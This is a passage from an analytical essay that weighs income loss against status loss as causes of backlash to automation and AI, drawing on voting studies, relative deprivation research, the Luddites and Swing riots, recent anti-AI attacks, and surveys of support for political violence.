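Politicians have been slow to make automation an issue. Gallego and colleagues found that British party manifestos rarely discussed digitalisation and that the Conservatives' comments on it were almost entirely positive. There are exceptions on the radical right, such as the French leader Marine Le Pen, who said in 2017 that the spread of robots at work caused many legitimate fears. In the United States, voters already knew that machines were replacing workers without hearing it from politicians. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, 35% named jobs being replaced by technology as a reason and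 32% named jobs going overseas.

Trump nonetheless campaigned on trade and took this message to areas with many robots. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, counted the 2016 candidates' visits to 722 commuting zones. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure, a fairly typical difference between zones, was associated with 0.83 more visits by Trump in October and 0.45 more in November. The October estimate is uncertain, and there was no clear association over the whole campaign. Clinton's visits showed no clear pattern.

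Trump may have gone to these places simply because Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin were closely contested, and any candidate would want to spend the last weeks of a campaign there. Petrova and colleagues adjusted for the population, industries and trade exposure of each zone, but not for how close the race was in each state.

In one speech they quote, given at a metal recycling plant in Pennsylvania, Trump appealed to both kinds of loss. He said globalisation had left millions of workers in poverty, and that skilled workers had seen "the jobs they loved" sent abroad. A listener might have responded to the promise of a wage or to the praise for skilled work. If Trump's visits won votes, some of the effect that *Political Machinery* attributes to robots came from his campaigning. Automation would still have played a part, but workers in places with more robots might have voted differently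 if another candidate had offered a different explanation and remedy.

Petrova and colleagues also examined how members of the House of Representatives voted in 2016, using scores that run from −1 for the far left to 1 for the far right. In areas with a lot of manufacturing, an extra unit of robot exposure was associated with a shift of 0.03 to the right since 2012, a small change on a 2-point scale. There was no such association nationwide. But representatives of more exposed areas tended to have more extreme scores, to the left or right, and this tendency was strongest where there was little manufacturing. Some of these representatives had probably moved left, which suggests that the political response to robots does not always favour the right.

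## How a threat to standing becomes hostility

Losing standing does not always make people angry. A clerk whose occupation loses prestige might feel ashamed, retrain, or stop caring. Relative deprivation theory tries to explain when anger follows. In this theory, people are relatively deprived when they compare themselves with others or with their own past, judge that they have less than they deserve, and resent it. Before joining a backlash, the clerk has to compare the job with something better, judge the difference unfair, get angry, blame someone and act, and many people stop before the last step.

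### Comparison, unfairness and anger

The sociologist Samuel Stouffer introduced the idea in 1949 to explain an odd result from surveys of American soldiers. Men in the Army Air Corps were promoted much faster than the military police, but were more frustrated about promotion. Stouffer argued that airmen compared themselves with other airmen, many of whom had already moved up. Routine workers might react the same way. If a firm retrains half its clerks for better jobs, the other half may be angrier than if nobody had moved.

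A comparison produces resentment only if people think they deserve better. Feather's *Analyzing relative deprivation in relation to deservingness, entitlement and resentment* makes this judgement central to the theory. What people think they deserve is separate from what they expect. When employees of a manufacturing company drew up one pay plan they expected and another they considered just, the two differed significantly. A worker can therefore see automation coming for years and still feel wronged by it, while someone who thinks the machine does the job better may not. The ladder question measures only where people place themselves, not whether they think they deserve better.

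In *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues combined 210 studies, published or completed by January 2010, that covered 186,073 people. They had found more than 860 studies but rejected about three quarters of them, often because the researchers had inferred deprivation from data such as income without asking people how they felt. Ciccolini's study of group incomes would be rejected for the same reason, as would the German comparison of people's status with their upbringing. Across separate samples, the average correlation between relative deprivation and its supposed effects, which ranged from protest to ill health, was 0.14. For collective behaviour such as protest it was 0.15, so deprivation accounted for about 2% of the variation in such behaviour.

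The correlations were higher when the deprivation and the response both concerned the individual or both concerned the group. A clerk who feels underpaid compared with a colleague can ask for a rise or look for a second job. If the complaint is that society looks down on clerks, those steps do little to help and protest makes more sense. The table gives the average correlations.

| Measure of relative deprivation | Same level | Different levels |
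|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Measures that include feelings or a judgement of unfairness | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| The same, with better-quality data | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Researchers often conclude from such results that group deprivation predicts collective action better than personal deprivation does. The table supports this only indirectly, because it pools protest with outcomes such as health and school performance. For collective behaviour alone, the correlation was 0.20 with feeling that one's group was worse off than another group and 0.16 with feeling personally worse off than a member of another group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For hostility to the political system, a category that includes voting intentions, the correlation was 0.23 for both comparisons, although this rests on only 19 tests. So the idea that people must feel deprived as a group may apply to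 protest, but there is little sign that it applies to voting.

The evidence on anger is also mixed. In nine projects where researchers asked people directly whether they felt angry or resentful, the average correlation was 0.34, the strongest in the review. But measures that included feelings correlated no more strongly with collective behaviour than those based only on people's estimates of a difference. This fits poorly with a theory in which anger leads to action, though few of the measures covered anger specifically. Nearly all the evidence also comes from surveys at a single point in time, which cannot rule out that people who join a protest come to see their treatment as unfair because they took part.

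Relative deprivation can be about money as well as respect. The studies in the review covered wages, housing and political power as well as social position, and a worker who resents an unfair pay cut fits the theory. The review therefore gives modest support to the premise that a loss of standing can move people to backlash if they think it unfair, but it does not show that lost standing moves them more than lost income.

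### Group identity and the fear of being overtaken

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, explains why people care about their group's standing as well as their own. People draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, and want those groups to compare well with others. Members of a group that compares badly can leave it, find a more flattering comparison, or challenge higher-standing groups. According to Smith and colleagues' summary of the research, people feel deprived as a group when they regard the difference between groups as illegitimate, see no prospect of improvement without a collective challenge, and cannot move into the better-placed group.

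A 55-year-old routine worker without a degree cannot easily become a professional, though a 25-year-old might. The theory therefore predicts more anger among workers who feel stuck. Kurer finds that support for right-wing populists fades after people leave routine work. This fits the prediction, although leaving also removes the daily worry about losing the job.

The theory is less clear about who becomes the target of hostility. One would expect a group that has fallen behind to challenge those above it, such as managers and graduates, and populists do attack elites. But the radical right also attacks immigrants, many of whom are poorer than its voters. One possible reason is that workers who cannot catch up with graduates compare themselves with immigrants instead, and take pride in being natives. Another is that people near the bottom want to stay ahead of those below them.

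Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013) tested the second idea with money in *Last-Place Aversion*. In one game, six players were randomly assigned different amounts, $1 apart, and shown the ranking. Each then received another $2 that they had to give to the player just above or just below them. Giving it to the player below meant being overtaken. For instance, a player with $2 who gave to the player with $1 would end up last, with $2 against $3. Most players still gave to the poorer neighbour, but the player second from the bottom gave to the richer one between a quarter and a half of the time. Neither choice changed the giver's own money, so fear of losing income cannot explain the result.

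In another game, players chose between a guaranteed payment and a gamble worth the same on average. The player in last place, who could move up by winning, gambled more often than the others. Kuziemko and colleagues also surveyed low-paid workers when the American minimum wage was $7.25 an hour. Support for raising it was generally over 80%, but was significantly lower among people earning between $7.26 and $8.25, who could end up on the lowest legal wage after a rise. They also had a financial reason for doubt, since they would gain less than workers on the minimum and might still lose their jobs if employers cut back.

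The giving game did not replicate well. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated it as one of 18 experiments, each with at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven replicated, but this one did not, according to FORRT's *Last-Place Aversion*, an entry in an online record of replications. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also failed to reproduce the result. When they changed the game so that players kept the same rank from round to round, they found that players had an extra dislike of being last and that players in most ranks disliked rank reversals.

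After two failed tests, one redesigned experiment is not enough evidence for a special fear of last place. The general dislike of being overtaken would matter more for automation, because most routine workers are nearer the middle than the bottom. However, the players in these games are strangers ranked by money, and refusing someone $2 is much less hostile than wanting to deport them.

### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

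If people mainly compare themselves with other people, losing a job to a machine might hurt their pride less than losing it to a colleague. *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (Technical University of Munich, 2019) describes how Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni examined this in 11 surveys and scenario studies with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America. In the first scenarios, participants imagined a company replacing its staff with either new employees or robots. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of those who imagined watching this happen preferred human replacements, compared with only 40% of those who imagined losing their own jobs.

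Participants also reported less sadness, frustration and anger at losing their own job to a robot than to a person, and rated the robot as less of a threat to their identity. Being replaced by an employee who relied on technology such as AI was also less of a threat to their self-worth. But they saw machines as the greater threat to their future role in the workforce. People who had recently become unemployed showed the same patterns. Fuchs concluded that someone who has lost a job to a robot needs new skills more than a boost to self-esteem.

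These results favour the income-loss thesis. Replacement by a machine seems to damage self-worth less than replacement by a person does, but to raise more fear about future work, which is a form of economic insecurity. The results do not rule out status loss, because a translator who loses work to AI may feel as talented as ever and still find that clients now think translation is easy. The scenarios also compared two ways of losing a job, so they cannot show that losing it to a robot leaves self-worth intact.

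People who work beside a machine may compare themselves with it after all. Inverse's *Robot Coworkers Are Coming* describes an experiment in which people competed against a robot for a prize by picking out the letter G from strings of letters. Guy Hoffman, one of the researchers, said participants thought they were worse at the job when the robot was there and tried less hard when it was faster. These participants competed directly with a real robot, whereas Granulo and colleagues' participants mostly had to imagine one.

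The finding about other people's jobs may matter as much politically. Most participants disliked seeing robots replace someone else, so some opposition to automation could come from people who have lost neither pay nor standing themselves.

### Whether machines increase or reduce prejudice

*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, reports 12 studies with 31,581 people in total. The first studies used surveys from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers also had more negative attitudes to immigrants, even after adjusting for political ideology and for worries about other threats to employment, such as companies moving jobs abroad. In the last study, an experiment on layoffs, new technology led participants to dismiss more immigrants.

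Further studies examined two possible links between worry about automation and support for tighter immigration rules. Realistic threat is the belief that immigrants compete for jobs and other resources. Symbolic threat is the belief that they endanger the group's values, identity or status. Both appeared to account for part of the association, which gives some support to both the income and status explanations. But the symbolic scale is a poor measure of whether people feel they have lost standing. One item, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, is about whether immigrants' moral and religious beliefs are incompatible with those of most Americans. A person could agree with this without feeling less respected.

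The layoff experiment is better evidence of cause and effect but weaker evidence about threatened workers, because participants chose whom to dismiss and their own jobs were safe. Some participants may also have assumed that immigrants did the work the new technology would take over, in which case their choices would reflect that belief more than hostility.

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, which reports six studies with 3,312 people. When robot workers became more salient, people felt more strongly that all humans belong to one group, a feeling the researchers call panhumanism, and differences of race and religion seemed less important to them. In a newspaper commentary, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, the researchers compare robots to the invading aliens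 in the film *Independence Day*, whose attack unites the people of Earth.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that automation and prejudice often go together. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, they think the effect on prejudice depends on how people picture automation. If people picture an abstract process in which firms gradually stop replacing staff who leave, they notice only that jobs are scarcer and see other groups as competitors. When they picture a particular robot taking a particular job, they see that workers of every background face the same competition from robots. Castelo told VICE, in *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism*, that prejudice falls only if people know that robots are replacing humans.

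This is plausible, and it fits the slow, hidden way in which routine jobs have disappeared. It fits the layoff experiment less well, because participants knew that technology was replacing workers and still dismissed more immigrants. They had to decide which humans kept their jobs, which meant dividing people into groups, and thinking about robots in general doesn't require that. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's result is therefore probably the better guide to politics when work is scarce, while the other result may describe what happens when a robot arrives and nobody has to compete for the remaining jobs.

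### Why people blame immigrants and trade

A machine cannot treat anyone unfairly, so a worker who feels wronged by automation has to blame somebody else. The employer who bought the machine is an obvious candidate, but many workers accept new technology because they think their firm would not survive without it. People also generally like what technology does for them. In a 2011 survey, only 6.9% of Americans said that more emphasis on developing technology would be bad.

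Automation also seems remote to most people. Two thirds of Americans in a 2016 survey expected machines to do much of the work people do now within 50 years, but four fifths thought their own jobs would still exist. When another survey that year asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, 3 of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Americans who were out of work in 2014 seemed more aware of automation.

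Opposing automation is also harder for politicians than promising a border wall or a tariff, because it means arguing against efficiency. Party messages seem to affect whom people blame. In 2016, strong Republicans were more hostile to trade than Democrats, which contradicted their party's traditional position but matched Trump's.

Some evidence suggests that workers threatened by automation blame immigration and trade instead. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more opposed to immigration and trade agreements, even among people with similar education, income, party loyalty and attitudes to other ethnic groups. The same was true of workers such as teachers and restaurant staff, whose jobs face little foreign competition. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Jobs at risk?* summarises research by Kaihovaara and Im in which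 the risk of automation mattered far more for attitudes to migration than the risk that a job would move abroad. If hostility to migrants were simply a reaction to foreign competition, the risk of a job moving abroad should have mattered more.

Yet a worker who understands the effects of automation can still want less immigration, because fewer people would then compete for the jobs that remain. This motive involves no mistake about the cause and no loss of status. It explains opposition to trade less well, since a teacher, for example, has little to gain from a tariff on steel. But trade has also destroyed some jobs, so people who blame it are sometimes right. Misattribution is a reasonable explanation for part of the hostility, but researchers cannot infer it just because a worker exposed to automation opposes immigration or trade.

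### Whether AI gives people someone to blame

Smith and colleagues argue that whom people hold responsible for a deprivation, and whether they think the process was legitimate, should affect how they respond. AI may make responsibility easier to assign, because a few well-known firms build the leading systems and their executives talk publicly about what AI will do to jobs. An illustrator can name the firm behind an image generator, whereas many factory workers could not have named the maker of the robot that replaced them. She may also believe that the firm trained the generator on her drawings without her permission. She then has someone to blame and a reason to call the loss unfair, even if she still thinks highly of her own talent.

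Others may never connect their loss to AI. If a firm uses AI to avoid hiring, a rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and may suspect that another applicant got the job before suspecting AI. Even those who know the cause could be angry at their manager, because the employer still decides whether to use AI. Most radical-right politicians have favoured faster adoption of AI, so they are unlikely to tell voters that AI firms are to blame. This could change, particularly outside the United States and China, where the leading AI firms are foreign and attacking them would suit a nationalist party.

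People who blame AI firms may still be hostile to immigrants. A voter can resent both an executive and a foreign competitor, and may think it easier to get a border closed than to stop a large company. Blaming AI firms also would not show whether a person is angry about lost income or lost status. An illustrator who blames them might want payment for her drawings, recognition for them, or both. She might demand regulation, join a strike or, at the extreme, support an attack on a firm.

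The experiments by Granulo, Gamez-Djokic, Jackson and their colleagues all predate ChatGPT. A new version of the layoff experiment could tell some participants only that a company was adopting AI, and tell others which firm had built the system and how much its executives stood to gain. If the second group laid off fewer immigrants and wanted tighter rules for the firm, that would suggest automation has turned people against outsiders partly because they had no human to blame. If the second group laid off just as many immigrants, scarce jobs would be the better explanation.

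## Violence against machines and their makers, from the Luddites to AI

Attacks on machines or their owners provide different evidence from votes, because the attackers have often said what they wanted. Their demands can help show whether they were defending their income, their standing or something else.

### The Luddites

The Luddites broke machines in the Midlands and the north of England between 1811 and 1816, in the name of a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. Most were framework knitters in and around Nottinghamshire, who made stockings and lace; croppers in Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth; or handloom weavers in Lancashire. The croppers and weavers faced new labour-saving machines, but the knitters' trade had used knitting frames for about two centuries. The knitters mostly attacked the frames of employers who cut pay, hired people without an apprenticeship or made shoddy goods.

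The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Workers destroyed an employer's property to put pressure on him, much as later workers did by striking. According to an essay on the Luddites hosted by Murray State University, large strikes were impractical because workshops were scattered over several regions. Trade unions were also illegal. If Hobsbawm is right, many Luddites had no particular objection to machines and were fighting mainly over pay.

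They had good reason to. According to the same essay, textile workers faced a bigger threat than machines. Trade restrictions during the war with Napoleon had closed export markets, and food prices rose while wages shrank. A column for Project Syndicate (2014) adds that people who worked at home had to keep paying to rent and maintain their equipment as the price of their products fell. If a hypothetical weaver sells cloth for 20 shillings a week and spends 4 on equipment, a 25% fall in the price of cloth cuts his earnings from 16 shillings to 11, or by 31%.

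E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), put more weight on the rights that workers believed law and custom gave them. Old statutes restricted some machines and required apprenticeships. The croppers campaigned to have these laws enforced, but in 1809 Parliament repealed the ones that covered the woollen trade. One of the knitters' declarations cited a seventeenth-century royal charter as authority to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France* describes a similar argument by the historian George Rudé, who thought that traditional values were the key to such popular protests in both countries.

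These customary rights protected both income and standing, which makes the two motives hard to separate. An apprenticeship rule kept out cheaper workers and also showed a man's neighbours that he was skilled. *La révolte des luddites*, a French edition of Thompson's chapter, presents the Luddites as fighting for their autonomy, the survival of their community and pride in work well done. These losses go beyond wages, but none of them is the same as losing other people's esteem. Thompson's account is therefore better evidence against a purely economic explanation than for the status-loss thesis.

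The timing of the attacks favours the income-loss thesis. Croppers had opposed finishing machines for years, but the largest wave of violence came when trade was poor and food was expensive. Hardship seems to have turned an old grievance into a revolt. Thompson records that some croppers would have accepted the machines if employers introduced them gradually and found other work for displaced workers, or if a tax on machine-finished cloth supported the unemployed. So at least some of the workers with the most craft standing to lose were willing to negotiate over compensation, though nobody can know whether it would have satisfied them.

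### The Swing riots

The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and take their name from "Captain Swing", the invented signature on many threatening letters. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting, attacks on the authorities and machine-breaking. The rioters were farm workers and village craftsmen, who often demanded higher wages and an end to threshing machines.

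Threshing separates grain from its husks. Farm workers did it by hand in winter, when there was little other work, and threshing provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They located the machines by searching 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. They compared these locations with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. At least one riot took place in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without. After controls for population, the share of farm workers and other differences, each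 recorded machine was associated with 0.39 more riots.

This association could be misleading. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, for example, which would make the link look weaker than it was. Caprettini and Voth therefore used heavy clay soil as an instrument. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and British clay was difficult land for wheat, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines for a reason that had nothing to do with local politics. Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, a parish with nothing else had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots. If clay affected riots only through machines, then

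riots caused by each recorded machine = 0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4

An effect of 6.4 riots per recorded machine is hard to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so machines would have caused 0.39 riots per parish, when only 0.31 took place. Most machines also never appeared in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of them. If there were about nine machines for every one recorded, each would have caused about 0.7 riots. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, from about 3 to 10 riots per recorded machine. Even at the low end, machines would account for nearly two thirds of the riots.

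The method would fail if clay soil influenced the riots in some other way. Before 1830, parishes with more clay were no more or less prone to unrest than others, and they had similar levels of poor relief and shares of farm workers. These checks are reassuring, but they cannot rule out a problem specific to 1830. For instance, the poor harvest that helped set off the riots might have done more damage in wheat-growing parishes.

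Machines led to less violence where workers had other ways to earn a living. Caprettini and Voth found that the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to one of 15 manufacturing centres as in the more distant half. It was also much weaker in areas with little enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms. Labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep on the commons, and losing the threshing work was worse for those who had already lost this second source of income. Caprettini and Voth treat both comparisons as suggestive, because the soil instrument was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

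The riots are some of the best historical evidence for the income-loss thesis. Threshing by hand was exhausting, unskilled work, and probably few labourers valued it for the prestige. Machines took away the money they needed to get through the winter, and the violence was worst where they had no other way to earn it. Parishes near towns were calmer. Concern for local standing does not explain this very well, because a labourer who moved to a factory town might replace his wage but would give up his place in the village. However, those parishes may have been calmer because some of the angriest men had left. Enclosure is also ambiguous evidence, because a family that lost its cow lost both milk and some of its independence.

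Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots show the importance of welfare systems that support people who lose from new technology. This is a reasonable inference from the results on other work and common land, but Caprettini and Voth did not test it. England already had poor relief, and they lacked the data to control for discontent with it.

The government sent in the army and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the riots may have slowed the spread of the machines. The working-paper version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that technology adoption and patenting rates fell for decades in areas that had riots.

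### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

Attacks connected with AI have been far fewer than the Swing riots, and most of the attackers have acted alone. Two attacks took place within a week in April 2026. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) describes the first, in which a man fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had recently backed a data centre. Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. A note on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS", and there was no other immediate sign of a motive.

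Four days later, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside the company's headquarters soon afterwards. The FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges in *Criminal Complaint* that Moreno-Gama started a fire at the house, then went to the offices to burn them down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured. Police found a document in which he apparently wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and encouraged others to attack AI executives. One part, about the danger AI poses to humanity, referred to "our impending extinction".

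Moreno-Gama faces federal charges over the fire and the device, and OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that California has also charged him with two counts of attempted murder. He is presumed innocent. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that it will treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. New details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), so his stated beliefs may not be a complete explanation.

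Other incidents have a looser connection with AI. In June 2026 the FBI announced that it had stopped a plot to attack a sporting event planned at the White House. According to an affidavit that Abrams cites, one suspect had been in contact with an anti-government group whose many complaints included data centres' water use. In June 2025, people in Los Angeles set fire to several driverless taxis during protests against immigration raids. The protests were not about automation, and the fires are not evidence of what the people who set them thought about driverless vehicles.

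The table sorts these incidents by the motive on record.

| Incident | Who acted | Motive on record | Type of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shots at a councillor's home, Indianapolis | One man | Opposition to data centres | Local grievance |
| Attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's offices | One suspect, not convicted | Belief that AI could cause human extinction | Fear of catastrophe |
| Plot against an event at the White House | Several suspects | Unclear; one had contact with a group that complained about data centres, among other things | Mostly unrelated |
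| Fires in driverless taxis, Los Angeles | People at a protest | None specific to the cars; the protest was about immigration | Unrelated or unknown |

None of the recorded motives is a lost job, lower pay or a loss of respect. On this evidence, neither the income-loss nor the status-loss thesis explains the recent attacks, but the evidence is thin. A three-word note contains little information about its writer. The FBI affidavit includes only the facts needed to justify an arrest, so it might omit any complaints Moreno-Gama had about work.

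Threats are more common than attacks, and many concern data centres. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, report that local officials around the United States have received threats and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. These arrests may not involve violence. For *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a law enforcement document showing that police scan social media for criticism of data centres, which is not violent either. Any count that combines lawful protest with threats and attacks would greatly exaggerate the violence. It would also attribute the reasons of ordinary protesters, such as worry about the local water supply, to the few people who attack someone.

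### Anti-technology extremism

Researchers who study extremism were studying hostility to technology well before the attacks of 2026. The best-known case is Theodore Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, who argued that the industrial system was beyond human control and that people were not suited to living in it. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), also by Abrams, distinguishes extremists who aim only to destroy a technology, or industrial society itself, from those who add hostility to technology to another cause. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines*, has found such hostility among anarchists, violent environmentalists and eco-fascists, who combine environmentalism with far-right ideas. In Germany, for example, the far-left Volcano Group sabotaged a Tesla factory because it regarded Elon Musk as a "techno-fascist".

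These groups tend to see technology as one vast machine that reduces people to cogs. This is a complaint about dignity, but it differs from the loss of status that the thesis describes. An extremist who believes that technology degrades everyone is not complaining about a fall in rank, and neither restoring the prestige of factory work nor raising wages would satisfy him.

Abrams thinks AI has changed the pattern because opposition to it can now be a worldview of its own and can contribute to violence without another ideology. She draws on a framework by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, who identifies three sources of grievance: changes in the economy, in the power of the state and other institutions, and in social and personal life. An attack over job loss would fit the first of these, though attackers have so far stated other motives.

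Veilleux-Lepage also believes that AI makes violence more likely because nobody clearly takes responsibility for the harm it does and because it develops faster than governments can regulate it. A few famous companies build the leading systems, but people can know who made a system and still find no court or official willing to hold the maker to account. The speed of development might make peaceful methods seem too slow, especially to someone who expects a catastrophe. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports a related concern that people may become desperate if they keep hearing that disruption from AI is inevitable.

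These explanations for why someone might turn to violence are plausible, but too few attacks have taken place to test them. Abrams writes that anti-technology violence is accelerating, but her main examples are three incidents from the first half of 2026, which are enough to cause concern but not to establish a trend. GNET also quotes a 2026 study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But supporting violence is very different from committing it, and fear of technology could mean fear of unemployment, surveillance or extinction.

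### Why findings about votes do not carry over to violence

A small shift among many voters can help a party gain power, but a single person can carry out an attack. In a hypothetical example, suppose 10 million workers have lost standing and 10 million have not, and that 20 people in the first group and 10 in the second commit an attack. The risk of violence would be twice as high among workers who had lost standing, yet only 1 in 500,000 of them would commit an attack. A survey of 10,000 workers would probably include no attackers. A study of only the attackers would find that two thirds had lost standing, but it could not show whether that was unusual without the same information about everyone else.

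The surveys that link automation to radical-right votes therefore cannot predict who will attack a machine or an executive. A grievance that is common among voters may play no part in the few attacks that occur. Something very rare, such as severe mental illness or membership of a violent group, could greatly affect the number of attacks without visibly affecting an election.

Violence also depends on opportunity and organisation. Caprettini and Voth found more riots in densely populated parishes and in those closer to Elham, the village where the first riot took place. Parishes that appeared to have sent more men to fight Napoleon also had more riots, perhaps because returning soldiers knew how to organise. Workers in these parishes were not necessarily angrier. The Luddites likewise relied on neighbours who knew their identities and kept quiet. A lone attacker does not need this support,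 so his attack is little evidence of what his neighbours or former colleagues want.

Workers also have more alternatives to violence now. Most Luddites and farm labourers could not vote and had no legal trade union. Workers today can vote and join unions, and rioting was partly a substitute for both. Opponents of AI have also had some political success. By June 2026, according to Abrams, fourteen American states were considering a pause in building data centres. If people turn to violence mainly when they see no other way to be heard, a loss that led to a riot in 1830 could lead to a protest vote today. It would then be a mistake to infer from the Swing riots that large job losses from AI will lead to similar violence, though Caprettini and Voth are right that the present calm is not guaranteed to last.

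### Status loss and the need for chaos

The most direct research on status and destructive attitudes concerns the "need for chaos", a term the political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux use for a wish to tear down the existing order without much concern for what replaces it. They measure it by asking people how far they agree, for example, that society should be burned to the ground. People who score highly are more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians because they expect the rumours to turn others against elites they dislike, not because they believe them.

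Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux link the need for chaos to frustrated ambition for status. Salon's *Why do people share conspiracy theories and fake news?* (2018) quotes Petersen as saying that it affects many "status-obsessed, yet marginalized individuals". The explanation therefore requires a desire for status as well as low status. It implies that a clerk who badly wants to be admired might develop a need for chaos when the occupation loses prestige, but one who has never cared much about rank would not.

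The effect of status loss also depends on whether people feel they have lost status personally or as a group. In Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux says that the link between status loss and the need for chaos is strongest among white men, and that personal status loss motivates them. Among Black men and women, and apparently white women, those who feel that their group has lost status have a lower need for chaos. Arceneaux suggests that members of a vulnerable group expect disorder to make them a target.

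This differs from the usual claim about relative deprivation, that people are more likely to protest when they feel their group has been treated unfairly. The two findings are compatible if they concern different kinds of behaviour. People who want better treatment for their group have a reason to organise and make demands, while someone who feels like a personal failure may prefer to see the whole system collapse. The Luddites were making demands, since they wanted particular employers to follow particular rules. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama does not fit the need for chaos well either, because its stated aim was to prevent a catastrophe.

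The research gives some support to the idea that lost standing can lead to backlash, but in a form that would be hard to connect with automation. It relies on survey correlations, so the wish for disorder may come before the feeling of lost status. It also measures an attitude, and the best-known outcome it studies is sharing rumours, which takes a few seconds and carries almost no risk.

Armaly and Enders (2024), in *Who Supports Political Violence?*, compared many psychological, political and social traits of Americans and found that a sense of being a victim was among the strongest predictors of support for political violence, along with authoritarianism, populism and white identity. Hedrih (2026), in *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions*, describes a survey in four European countries in which people who felt that society shut out their group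 were more likely to support violence, though how they felt about politics could strengthen or weaken this link. People can feel victimized or shut out after an unfair pay cut as well as after a loss of respect, so neither finding shows that status matters more than income.

### Approval of violence and willingness to commit it

Far more people approve of political violence than are willing to take part in it. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* (Pear, 2026) reports on a 2022 survey of 8,620 American adults on whether violence was justified to achieve any of 17 political aims. Between 35% and 50% of Republicans, depending on how strongly they identified with the party, thought it was usually or always justified for at least one aim, compared with 25% to 27% of Democrats. Yet fewer than 3% of respondents were very or completely willing to threaten, injure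 or kill someone for political purposes, and this willingness did not differ significantly between the parties.

Party loyalty predicted approval of violence but not willingness to commit it. The same could be true of status loss. If people who feel disrespected are more likely to call violence justified, they may be expressing anger, which doesn't show that they are more likely to act. Even the 3% figure is self-reported, and almost none of those people will ever attack anyone.

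Surveys may exaggerate approval of violence too. Pear notes that the difference between the parties depended on which aims the survey listed. A 2025 Politico poll found that 24% of Americans thought violence was justified in some instances, but respondents did not have to specify which, so they could have been thinking of self-defence or a revolution against a dictator. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, describes a study in which Ryan Kennedy used AI to ask follow-up questions and found far less support than ordinary polls had.

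Public support for political violence need not rise when attacks do. *Political Violence*, the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's summary of surveys carried out since 2022, reports that support in the United States fell in mid-2026, within months of the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco.

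## Whether past compensation reduced the backlash

In 1962 the United States set up a scheme to compensate workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, and European governments have supported workers in declining industries for decades. These programs offer only an indirect test of premise 4, that money does not restore standing, because researchers have mostly measured votes rather than whether people felt respected again. If the payments did not reduce the backlash, they may have been too small or too late. Evidence that they did reduce it would count against the conclusion that cash alone cannot prevent the backlash, provided that people received cash rather than other help.

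### Generous and less generous countries

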